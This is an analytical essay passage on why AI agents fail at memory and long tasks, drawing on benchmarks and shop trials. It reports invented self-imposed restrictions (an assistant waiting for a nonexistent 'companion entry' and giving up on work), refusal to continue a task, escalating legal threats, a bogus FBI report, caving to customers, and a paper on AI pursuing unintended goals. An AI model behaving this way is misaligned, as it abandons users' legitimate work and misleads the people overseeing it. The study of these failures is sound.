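The café's records might show that Mona had forgotten an order, but finding where the process failed requires a more controlled setting. *Know It, Act on It*, published in July 2026, tested whether AI assistants remember what users have revealed about themselves and whether they act on it. It used 1,000 preferences and personal facts belonging to 50 invented people, and wrote each into a chat history in three ways. For example, a user with a pollen allergy might say so directly, ask for help with an email that happens to mention sneezing, or describe symptoms on windy spring days without naming the allergy.

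Each assistant then took two tests in separate sessions. One was a direct question about the fact, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The other was a task in which the fact should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, with no mention of the allergy. An AI judge compared the assistant's plan with one from the same model without any chat history, to see which took the allergy into account. Models without the history got fewer than 3% of the direct questions right, so guessing wasn't enough to pass.

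Some of the 16 systems kept the whole chat history in the context window, so they could not fail to save or retrieve a fact. One of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly recalled 99.3% of the facts that users had stated directly, but only 49% of those they had mentioned in passing. Even when it could recall a fact, it acted on it only about two-thirds of the time, and no other system did better. The histories averaged about 30,000 tokens, which is roughly the size of the window in the first Vending-Bench and a small fraction of what Claude Sonnet 4.6 can accept, so these failures happened even though the model had the full text available.

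GPT-4o mini did much worse with the whole history in its window, acting on only 16.3% of the facts it could recall. With Mem0, a memory system that saves short facts and fetches a selection of them, the figure rose to 54.6%. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable because they cover different sets of recalled facts, but the same model also did better in Vending-Bench with less text in its window, which partly supports the overload explanation.

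All 722 failures in the two-step test described earlier came from the assistant with Mem0. The table shows whether the original passage of conversation corrected the answer, or whether only a plain statement such as "This user has a pollen allergy" did.

| How the user revealed the fact | Cases | Fixed by the passage | Fixed only by the plain statement | Fixed by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated it directly | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
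| Mentioned it in passing | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Implied it | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| All cases | 722 | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

The paper classifies the three outcomes as failures of retrieval, comprehension and application, and concludes that comprehension is the main problem. That would make most of the 722 cases reasoning failures, because the model had the passage but couldn't extract the right fact from it.

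In many of the middle column's cases, the original problem may instead have been that Mem0 didn't fetch its note when the user asked about a picnic. Mem0 normally shows the model short facts that it extracted when it saved the conversation, not old passages, so a successful fetch would have given the model something close to the plain statement. The assistant had also answered the direct question correctly in all 722 cases, which suggests that Mem0 had already saved a usable version of the fact. On this interpretation, the model's difficulty with the raw passage would be a second weakness, which the test itself exposed.

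On that interpretation, up to about 84% of the cases could be memory failures, compared with the 30.7% that the paper attributes to retrieval. Checking which notes Mem0 fetched for each task would show whether that interpretation is correct. Only the 16.2% that neither step fixed are clearly reasoning failures, and they come from a small model released in 2024.

### Checking what the memory system kept

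*MemFail*, published in May 2026, does examine the memory itself. It tested four memory systems, including Mem0, by giving them short texts to store and later asking questions that depended on those texts. For each fact a question required, an AI judge checked in order whether the store contained any trace of it, whether the stored version kept the important details, whether the system had fetched it, and whether the model had used it correctly. The first "no" identified the point of failure. The judge agreed with human graders on 98.4% of 364 classifications.

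The researchers wrote five sets of questions to test particular stages. Two of the sets, with 100 questions each, test conditional rules. In one example, a man called Thorne starts building clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The system saved that Thorne builds automatons and keeps a motivation chart on the wall, but not the threshold of 8. When a user said that Thorne was at 5 out of 10 and asked whether he would start one, the model answered "Probably not" and added that he might tinker. The correct answer was a definite no, which the model could not infer from the notes.

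Another set consists of 92 chains of facts. In one, Carlos adores rainy afternoons, rainy afternoons prompt him to bake banana bread, and banana bread makes him post cheerful photos. The model is asked what he ends up doing on the afternoons he adores. A search by meaning easily finds the first fact because it resembles the question. Here it missed the other two and returned a note about somebody else's scarves, and the model guessed that Carlos backs up files.

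The remaining sets test whether a system can combine several preferences of the same kind, such as three styles of hat, and whether it can remember details about one person without attributing them to another. Most errors on the chains and the lists of preferences came from failing to fetch saved facts, while summarising caused most of the errors on conditional rules. The systems rarely failed to save a fact in some form, except for Mem0, which often left out details of longer texts entirely.

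In the sample they checked by hand, human graders found 56 facts that the system had never saved, 52 that it had garbled in summarising and 106 that it hadn't fetched. They found no reasoning failures. These proportions are weak evidence of how often each kind of failure occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the questions to be difficult for memory systems.

The near absence of reasoning failures seems to conflict with *Know It, Act on It*, in which a sizeable minority of failures persisted even after the researchers stated the fact outright. The difference probably comes from the questions. *MemFail* asks directly about the stored fact, so the model only has to apply it. When a user with a pollen allergy asks for help with a picnic and doesn't mention pollen, the model has to notice for itself that the allergy matters. A shop agent usually has to notice relevant facts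 for itself too, because nobody asks it how many napkins it has already bought just before it orders more.

*MemFail* compared summaries with saving every conversation word for word. Saving everything did best on conditional rules, where summaries tend to drop the condition, and worst on chains and lists of preferences, because the search had more trouble finding all the scattered pieces. Fetching 20 notes instead of 5 helped with the lists but did little for facts that a summary had already damaged.

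Using a more capable model inside the memory system generally failed to improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it, partly because such models can write wordier notes that clutter the context window. The comparison covered models such as GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest current models might do better. But they would still have to work with what the system had saved and fetched.

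## Weak reasoning over long tasks

An agent with perfect memory can still fail if it draws the wrong conclusion from an order and never corrects it. Running a shop takes thousands of small decisions, so even an agent that gets nearly all of them right will make some errors. How much harm those errors do depends largely on whether the agent notices them.

### How errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability p^n:

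| Success rate per step | Completes 100 steps | Completes 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |

These two agents are hard to tell apart on a single step, but on tasks of 1,000 steps, one finishes more than a third and the other almost none.

An agent can complete longer tasks if it repairs its errors. Suppose it fixes a share r of them before they do lasting damage. Each step then ruins the task with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and the chance of completing n steps is [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^n. An agent with a 99% success rate per step that repairs nine errors in ten completes 1,000 steps 37% of the time, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. If it repairs 99 in 100, it succeeds 90% of the time.

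Some errors can't be undone, such as a payment to a fraudulent supplier, but many others never ruin anything. Claudius made many mistakes in its first month and the shop stayed open, so the first formula is too pessimistic for most shopkeeping. It fits best where each step builds on the last and nobody checks for errors.

### The delivery that had not arrived

Agents in the first Vending-Bench, the simulated vending machine business, often failed to repair a very small error. Backlund and Petersson found that their breakdowns usually began in the same way:

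1. The agent ordered goods and received a confirmation email with an expected arrival date.
2. On the morning of that date, it assumed that the goods had arrived and told its helper to stock the machine.
3. The delivery wasn't due until later in the day, so the helper reported that the items weren't there.
4. The agent treated this as a serious problem and went off to solve it.

A person could have waited for the email that announces each delivery, or looked in the storeroom again later.

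In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent also got a rule wrong. It thought it would fail after ten days without a sale, when the rule was ten days without paying the daily fee. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to an imaginary executive team, and declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, the agent reported the charges to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center as "automated cyber financial crime". When the program prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and that only law enforcement could deal with the matter. By its own count, it still had $476 of its starting $500, enough for another 238 days of fees.

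Other models reacted differently to the same kind of misunderstanding. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini eventually began typing its tool calls as ordinary text, so it did nothing for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro said it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money.

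A false belief about timing triggered the breakdowns in these runs, but most of the damage came from the agent never checking again. Either could count as the cause under a one-change test. Telling the agent that deliveries come in the afternoon would fill a knowledge gap and probably prevent the breakdown. A rule to look in the storeroom again the day after any failed restocking might also prevent it, without telling the agent anything about delivery times. Backlund and Petersson don't report trying either change.

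One run that recovered suggests that the failure to check was the cause. Gemini 2.0 Flash also concluded that its business had failed and spent hundreds of messages doing nothing useful, including begging for something to do. Then it reread an email and noticed that the date was later than its attempt to restock. It tried again and made some sales. So the false belief was not enough by itself to ruin a run, though this is only one case and the agent may have been lucky.

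A more general reason to blame the failure to check is that a shop has countless local facts that could surprise an agent, and supplying one of them removes only one possible cause of error. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's second-shortest run, the agent went wrong because of a different belief. It had not understood how to stock the machine, but it blamed poor sales on the location and began looking into permits for a new site. In the formula, telling the agent about delivery times raises p slightly, while a habit of checking raises r for errors of every kind.

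The trigger was therefore arguably a knowledge gap, and the collapse that followed was a reasoning failure. Forgetting is a poor explanation for the first mistake, because the agent was acting on the delivery date it had received. Agreeableness doesn't explain the letters to the FBI, because nobody had asked the agent to write them.

### Following a plan that is already written

The vending machine agents had to gather information, make plans and carry them out, and they could have failed at any of these. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that supplies the knowledge and the plan, so a model can fail only at carrying out the plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. The plan was a sequence of these words, and on each turn the model had to look up the next word's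 number and add it to a running total.

In the first experiment, seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families had to answer without reasoning beforehand. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

A constant error rate cannot easily explain this. A model that gets each step right with probability p can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. At 99% accuracy per step, it should reach 69 steps before its chance of a perfect run falls to 50%. Qwen3-32B fell below 50% within 15 steps, so its accuracy must have dropped during the run.

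The drop might have occurred because the text became too long for the models or because the models copied their own mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With an error-free record, models with more than 200 billion weights were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the worse the next answer became, even for larger models.

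Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It makes sense for a system that began as a text predictor, because a record full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer. Since one error makes the next more probable, the first formula's assumption of independent steps is too optimistic. Something similar may have happened in the FBI run, where every alarmed email became part of the input for the next.

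Deleting earlier turns reduced the effect in models that answered without reasoning first. This could be another reason GPT-4o mini did better in Vending-Bench with a smaller context window, which would have dropped old mistakes sooner. Telling models to check their own answers helped less reliably.

Training models to reason before they answer worked much better. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in the record were wrong as when they were all right. Reasoning also let models do far more additions in a single turn. Without it, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do more than six. The table shows how many additions each of four reasoning models could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, and the success rate per step this implies if errors are independent.

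| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied success rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The top and bottom rows differ by less than 0.2 percentage points per step, but GPT-5 could keep going about 18 times as long.

Sinha and colleagues call these failures of execution, and argue that people have mistaken them for an inability to reason. By the categories used for the lamp shop, they still count as reasoning failures, because the model has every fact it needs. The task is harder than shopkeeping in that a single wrong addition spoils the total, but much easier in other ways, because nothing unexpected happens and there is only one correct action. The researchers say that doing well on it is necessary for long real-world tasks but not sufficient. They also found self-conditioning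 in more realistic tests, including one in which agents shop online.

### Stating one action and taking another

An agent can also work out the right action and then take a different one. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a gambling game. The agent has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from a row of coloured buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own average. It has to divide the presses between the best button it has found so far and others that might be better.

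A standard solution, the upper confidence bound rule, gives each button a score, commonly m + √(2 ln t / k), where m is the button's average reward so far, k is how often the agent has pressed it, and t is the total number of presses. Buttons the agent has rarely pressed get a large bonus because their averages are still uncertain, and the agent presses untried buttons first.

The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a medium-sized Google model, to write out this rule, compute the scores and act on them. Over 64 games, the model's written calculation identified the correct button in 87% of cases. But it pressed that button only 21% of the time, while 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.)

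The same habit appeared when the researchers let the models play freely. With ten buttons, the 27B model tried only 6.5 on average, and it mostly stopped trying new ones after ten presses. When the researchers made it press every button once at the start, its results came close to those of the upper confidence bound rule. This is a form of scaffolding, though it also gives the model information it would not otherwise have collected. Training two smaller versions with rewards also improved their play, and adding a bonus for untried buttons raised the share they tried from 50% to 70%.

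A shop agent would make the same error if it concluded that it should try a new supplier and then reordered from the old one. Schmied and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to larger models but didn't test any. In the tool experiment described earlier, GPT-5 recognised its need for tools more reliably than it used them, so newer models have not fully closed the gap.

### Consistent and random errors

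An agent that fails a task may make the same error every time the task is rerun, or a different one each time. Suppose three agents each make two guesses at the price of a tungsten cube that cost $80. An agent's bias is the difference between its average guess and $80. Its variance is the average squared distance of its guesses from their average. Its average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

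| Guesses | Bias squared | Variance | Random share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 and $50 | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| $50 and $110 | 0 | 900 | 100% |
| $40 and $80 | 400 | 400 | 50% |

The first two agents have the same average error, but only the first errs predictably. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use this split to ask how very capable AI would fail. If an AI steadily pursued an unintended goal, its errors would be mostly bias, whereas the errors of a "hot mess" would be mostly variance. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

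The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. They used a probability-based version of the split for the exam questions and checked which software tests the models' code passed for the programming tasks. Errors were more random on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions.

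Harder questions might lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more random.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their errors on easy questions became less random. On the hardest questions, the random share of errors tended to rise with size, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Making those models larger reduced bias faster than variance, so they may have learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

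Averaging several answers reduces only the random part of the error. If the third agent in the table averaged ten independent guesses, its variance would fall from 400 to 40, but its squared bias would stay at 400. The researchers found the same pattern when they averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions. Averaging is of limited use to a shopkeeper, who can't place ten different orders with a supplier and average the results.

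Critics on the forum LessWrong objected to how much the paper concludes from this. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that a model that makes almost no errors could still count as highly incoherent if those few errors were random. He also notes that on four of five groups of questions, errors became less random as the Gemma3 models got larger. In replies collected under *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, the paper's researchers conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word and that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, but they defended the finding about task length as "extremely robust".

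*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation for that finding, which is that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, even if the model did not become less consistent as it went on. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out, because the researchers observed which attempts ran long and did not assign the lengths at random.

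The split is also limited as a way to diagnose agents, because it describes the pattern of errors and not their cause. An agent that has never seen the wholesale price may guess a different figure each time, so a knowledge gap can produce random errors. An agreeable agent may give in to every customer, which looks like bias. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the random share combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

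In the delivery breakdowns, the error was fairly consistent, with several models misreading the arrival date in the same way, but outcomes varied between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average result of all the models but sold nothing in one of its five runs.

### How long a task agents can now finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, publishes the best-known measure of performance on long tasks. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than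 people.

These horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. The second estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough.

METR added much longer tasks for its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

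The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

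An agent with a 50% horizon of one work week (40 hours) would still fail about half of its week-long tasks. If errors occurred at a constant rate and the agent never recovered from them, it would have an 80% chance of finishing a 13-hour task, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

METR's results suggest that a constant error rate doesn't fully explain real failures. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A constant error rate alone would have produced mixed results on nearly all of them. The tasks GPT-5 always failed probably contained some particular obstacle that more attempts would not have overcome.

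Most of METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can check, and agents do worse without these. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, citing MIT Technology Review). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

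Work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates of AI time horizons with the companies' own data on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so a year of running a vending machine isn't necessarily a year-long task by its definition. Many of the days are nearly separate problems. They become connected when an agent carries a false belief from one day into the next, as the one that wrote to the FBI did. Newer models always last the full year in Vending-Bench 2, so they must either make fewer such errors or recover from them, unless the new scaffolding explains the improvement.

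## Failures with several causes at once

Changing one thing to see whether a failure goes away works well when the failure has a single cause. But many of the agents' failures seem to have had two or three causes. Removing one may then change little, because another is enough to produce the same mistake.

### Two causes of one bad sale

Suppose an agent that sells metal cubes can't see what they cost and is too eager to please. When customers haggle, it sells below cost in 60% of conversations. An experimenter reruns the haggling many times, with two possible changes: showing the agent the cost price, and giving it a firmer role as a seller. The table gives the probability of a loss-making sale in each version.

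| | Usual role | Firmer role |
|---|---|---|
| Cost price hidden | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Cost price shown | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Showing the price and making the role firmer together lower the probability by 0.55, but showing the price alone lowers it by only 0.05, and the firmer role alone by only 0.10. An experimenter who tested the changes only separately might conclude that both causes are minor and look for a third. Each change has little effect alone because an agent that knows the cost but can't say no still gives in, while a firm agent that doesn't know the cost holds out for a price that is too low.

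The separate tests might not detect an effect. With 100 reruns of each version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, since √(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100) ≈ 0.07. A fall of 5 or 10 points could easily be due to chance.

How much of the total fall each change gets credit for depends on the order. If the price comes first, it gets 0.05 and the role gets the remaining 0.50. If the role comes first, it gets 0.10 and the price gets 0.45. The Shapley method averages over every possible order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to divide the gains of a joint venture among the partners. Here it gives:

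- **cost price:** (0.05 + 0.45)/2 = 0.25
- **firmer role:** (0.10 + 0.50)/2 = 0.30

The shares add up to the full 0.55. The method also works with more causes, but it needs results for every combination, so four causes require 16 versions of the experiment.

Shapley shares divide the credit evenly, but they don't predict the effect of any one change. If a shop owner only shows the agent the cost price, the fall will be 0.05, or 0.45 if the agent already has the firmer role. Neither figure matches the 0.25 share, so the four probabilities in the table are more useful than the two shares.

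A failure can also require two causes at once. If the agent sold at a loss only when it was both ignorant of the cost and eager to please, correcting either problem alone would cut the probability from 0.60 to 0.05. Two researchers could then each run a sound test of a different cause and wrongly conclude that it was the whole explanation.

### Luna and the late employee

In August 2026, Luna, the agent that manages Andon Labs' store in San Francisco, recommended dismissing an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna's own staff handbook required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued. But the handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory, and Luna routinely forgave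 the employee. Andon Labs finally prompted it to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

Forgetting the handbook can't easily explain everything. According to TechFeed, Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass, so it knew about the lateness. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had also given warnings and arranged extra training for months. A manager who wants to make a profit shouldn't need a handbook to see the problem with an employee who once opened the store 68 minutes late. So Luna may have been reluctant to act against the employee, or may not have drawn the obvious conclusion.

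Luna was sometimes strict. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna once told the same employee to "STOP" when they were about to leave the store unattended. But after the dismissal, Luna recommended a replacement who had missed their first scheduled interview. Forgetting seems an unlikely reason for that choice, since Luna had just dismissed somebody for unreliability. Andon Labs says that current agents follow direct instructions but are bad at retaining knowledge for long periods and at acting unprompted.

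The company's reminder dealt with both weaknesses at once. It sent Luna to find the policy, and it asked a leading question that an agreeable agent could take as a hint that its owners wanted the employee gone. To separate the two, Andon Labs could restart a saved copy of Luna from just before the reminder, in a simulation with no real job at stake, and compare four versions:

1. no message
2. the text of the handbook, without comment
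3. the question about the employee, without the handbook
4. both.

If the handbook alone leads Luna to the decision, the delay was mostly a memory failure. If the question alone does, Luna could have reached the decision without the policy, and the question either made it think or hinted at the answer. Asking the same question about a punctual employee would help distinguish the two. If Luna recommends dismissing that person too, it is following the hint.

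Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models. The most advanced ones reached the same verdict as Luna, and weaker ones were more hesitant. But these replays changed the model but not the memory or the question, so they can't show why Luna waited. A rerun to test that would also have to use the model Luna ran on, and press accounts disagree about whether it was Claude Opus 4.8 (The Star) or Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Stan).

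### The discount codes that came back

Either forgetting or agreeableness could explain why Claudius broke its promise to end discount codes. Anthropic suspected both weaknesses during the shop's first phase and found that "learning and memory were substantial challenges".

The shop's records could show whether the promise was still in the context window when Claudius issued the first new code. If it was, forgetting is not the explanation. If it wasn't, someone could rerun that customer's request in four versions, with the promise either missing or restored, and with Claudius either serving the customer or acting as an outside auditor. The table shows whether we would expect Claudius to grant or recommend the code under different explanations.

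| Version | Forgetting alone | Agreeableness alone | Either is enough | Only both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise missing, serves the customer | Code | Code | Code | Code |
| Promise restored, serves the customer | No code | Code | Code | No code |
| Promise missing, acts as auditor | Code | No code | Code | No code |
| Promise restored, acts as auditor | No code | No code | No code | No code |

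The second and third versions are the usual tests, which change one thing at a time. When either problem alone is enough to cause the failure, the agent still fails in both tests, and only the last version shows that memory and agreeableness mattered.

If Claudius made the promise only to agree with the employee who had criticised the staff discount, restoring the promise might do little good, because Claudius could give in just as easily to the next customer's plea.

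### What improved Project Vend?

In the second phase of Project Vend, besides the new models, instructions, research procedures and AI chief executive, Anthropic gave Claudius a customer database, a tool for setting reminders, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. A second agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to profit from tungsten cubes. The adjustments continued throughout, so there was no clear boundary between the phases.

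The customers, Anthropic's employees, had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have reduced the discounts even if the agent had not changed.

Anthropic bases its view that the procedures helped and the chief executive didn't on watching the business, but observation alone can't separate the effects of changes that overlap in time. The Wall Street Journal's newsroom trial tested the old and new set-ups with the same reporters, but it changed every component at once, and the reporters had already spent a week learning to fool the agent before the new set-up was tested.

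A better test would replay the same recorded customer requests to different versions of the shop. Treating the model, instructions, tools, procedures and chief executive as five separate changes gives 32 combinations. A cheaper design needs only 12:

- the complete old set-up and the complete new one
- five versions that each add one change to the old set-up
- five versions that each remove one change from the new set-up.

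Adding each fix alone to the original setup, and removing each one alone from the improved setup, would reveal causes that mask each other. In the cube example, showing the cost price improves the result by only 0.05 when nothing else has changed, but hiding it again in the improved shop worsens the result by 0.45. Replaying identical requests would also rule out tired customers as the explanation.

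### 2,096 failures by personal assistants

The shops provide only a handful of incidents. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) covers a much larger set of failures. It followed six AI systems through simulated daily lives and recorded where each task stalled.

The simulation follows eight people for 60 days each, including a retired tenant and a caregiver returning to work. Each life contains 24 problems, or targets, for a total of 192. Nobody tells the assistant what they are. In one, an insurer lists a premium as unpaid although the bank has a receipt for it. The assistant has to notice the conflict, consult both parties and protect the user before Day 37. It can read and compare records, save notes, contact people, ask the user for approval and carry out approved actions. It succeeds if the simulation confirms that it has resolved the problem or preserved an option that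 the user would otherwise have lost.

Each system went through every life three times, so there were 3,456 attempts. Of these, 2,096 failed.

In 1,038 of the failures (49.5%), the assistant had obtained all the key facts before the deadline. For five of the systems, the researchers could also check the model's input in two of the three runs. Those runs included 1,295 failures. In 460 of them (35.5%), the key facts were still in the last input the model received while it could still act, so missing or forgotten key facts can't explain these failures. The share of such cases ranged from 22% of Gemini's failures to 75% of DeepSeek's.

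The 14-point difference between the two percentages roughly estimates how often an assistant obtained the key facts and then no longer had them in view. The estimate is rough because the two percentages cover different sets of runs.

Zhang and colleagues then gave each failure one label for its main problem. AI reviewers proposed the labels, and people checked them against the logs. The team excluded 160 failures caused only by ordinary limits, such as a quota, which left 1,936. The table gives the four largest groups as shares of each system's labelled failures.

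| System | Success rate | Information gap | Action selection | Self-imposed restriction | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.6% | 46.9% | 10.4% | 2.4% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.3% | 18.6% | 16.2% | 20.6% | 29.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.3% | 10.1% | 23.4% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 35.8% | 24.9% | 12.9% | 29.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 35.2% | 23.4% | 9.3% | 23.1% |
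| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 13.7% | 47.7% | 22.3% | 11.8% |
| All six | 39.4% | 30.2% | 21.3% | 18.9% | 21.3% |

The rest were errors in keeping track of the situation (6.4%) and operations that the assistant carried out wrongly (2.0%).

The label "information gap" can cover knowledge gaps, where the assistant never obtained the facts, reasoning failures, where it read them but didn't combine them, and memory failures, where it didn't retain them. The researchers used this label only when they had no evidence of a more specific problem.

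Some of the gaps in knowledge come from the design of the test. Each life releases 68 to 71 records, but an assistant may open only 46 of them directly. The five systems that shared a standard set-up had always used up this allowance by Day 39. They could still learn new facts by comparing two records, which had a separate allowance. In a sample of 80 failures, 35 lacked key facts at the deadline, and in 15 of those a comparison would have supplied them. In five of the 15, the assistant had already learned something new from a comparison during the same run. Those five failures can reasonably be attributed either to the missing facts or to the failure to use a known method.

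"Action selection" means the assistant missed a permitted opportunity, or tried something ineffective and didn't adapt. Grok did this most. It took no adequate action on 128 of the 289 problems it correctly identified in time.

A "self-imposed restriction" is a condition that the assistant invented. In one run, Qwen asked for a rent review and was refused on the grounds that the evidence didn't match the procedure. It guessed that a record was missing and saved a note to retry after a "companion entry" appeared. Five days later it reported that it hadn't retried because there was no such entry, though the rejection had never required one. The task stopped because Qwen reached a false conclusion and then remembered it accurately. Qwen began a new conversation each day, so without the note it might have tried again.

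Systems with similar scores could fail on different problems. Fable solved 208 of its 576 problems and Qwen 206, but 76 of Fable's successes were on problems that Qwen failed in the matching run, and 74 of Qwen's were on problems that Fable failed. Many failures also depended more on the system than on the problem. In 425 cases, one of the five systems with the standard set-up failed the same problem in all three runs. In 305 of those cases, another system solved the problem at least once.

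GPT-6 Astra was much more likely than DeepSeek to succeed after correctly identifying a problem. Of the 275 problems that both correctly identified in time, Astra succeeded on 262 and DeepSeek on 207. But Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, and the other five models did not. Its lead may come from the model, the software or both, and running one model in both set-ups would help to separate their effects.

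*OptionWorld* reveals little about agreeableness, because none of its six kinds of problem centres on a person pressing for something the assistant should refuse, and it has no label for giving in.

### Three attempts to restart stalled tasks

Zhang and colleagues followed up the labels with three experiments, each of which changed a suspected cause. In the first, they restarted Gemini from three moments at which it lacked key facts, three times under each condition. At two of these moments, it never succeeded without help and always succeeded when given the missing facts in a table. When they swapped the table's rows and columns, it succeeded in two of three attempts at each moment.

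At the third moment, adding the missing facts did not clearly solve the problem. A college was granting a worker 400 hours of training credit, while the certification rules recognised 720 with a supervisor's proof. None of the six attempts with added facts was a confirmed success. The reviewers couldn't settle five of them because they couldn't tell whether Gemini had asked the college to reconcile the figures or had simply assumed that the worker was entitled to 720. Gemini may therefore have made a reasoning error that the missing knowledge had hidden.

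The second experiment tested reminders on two tasks where the assistant already had the facts. A general reminder to review unfinished matters produced no adequate action in six attempts. A more specific reminder, which mentioned following up and retrying, produced adequate action in one of three attempts on each task. Only one of these two actions led to success. In the other case, the assistant asked the right question on the day of the deadline but carried out the solution five days late. Two adequate actions in six attempts, compared with none, is weak evidence that the more specific wording helped.

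Suitable tasks for this experiment were hard to find because, even with detailed logs, it is difficult to show that a failure has just one cause. The researchers drew 12 of the 412 failures labelled action-selection at that stage and looked for cases where the assistant had the facts, understood them, had time left and wasn't following an invented rule. Only two qualified. One of the others involved an invented rule, and the records for the remaining nine weren't enough to confirm all four conditions.

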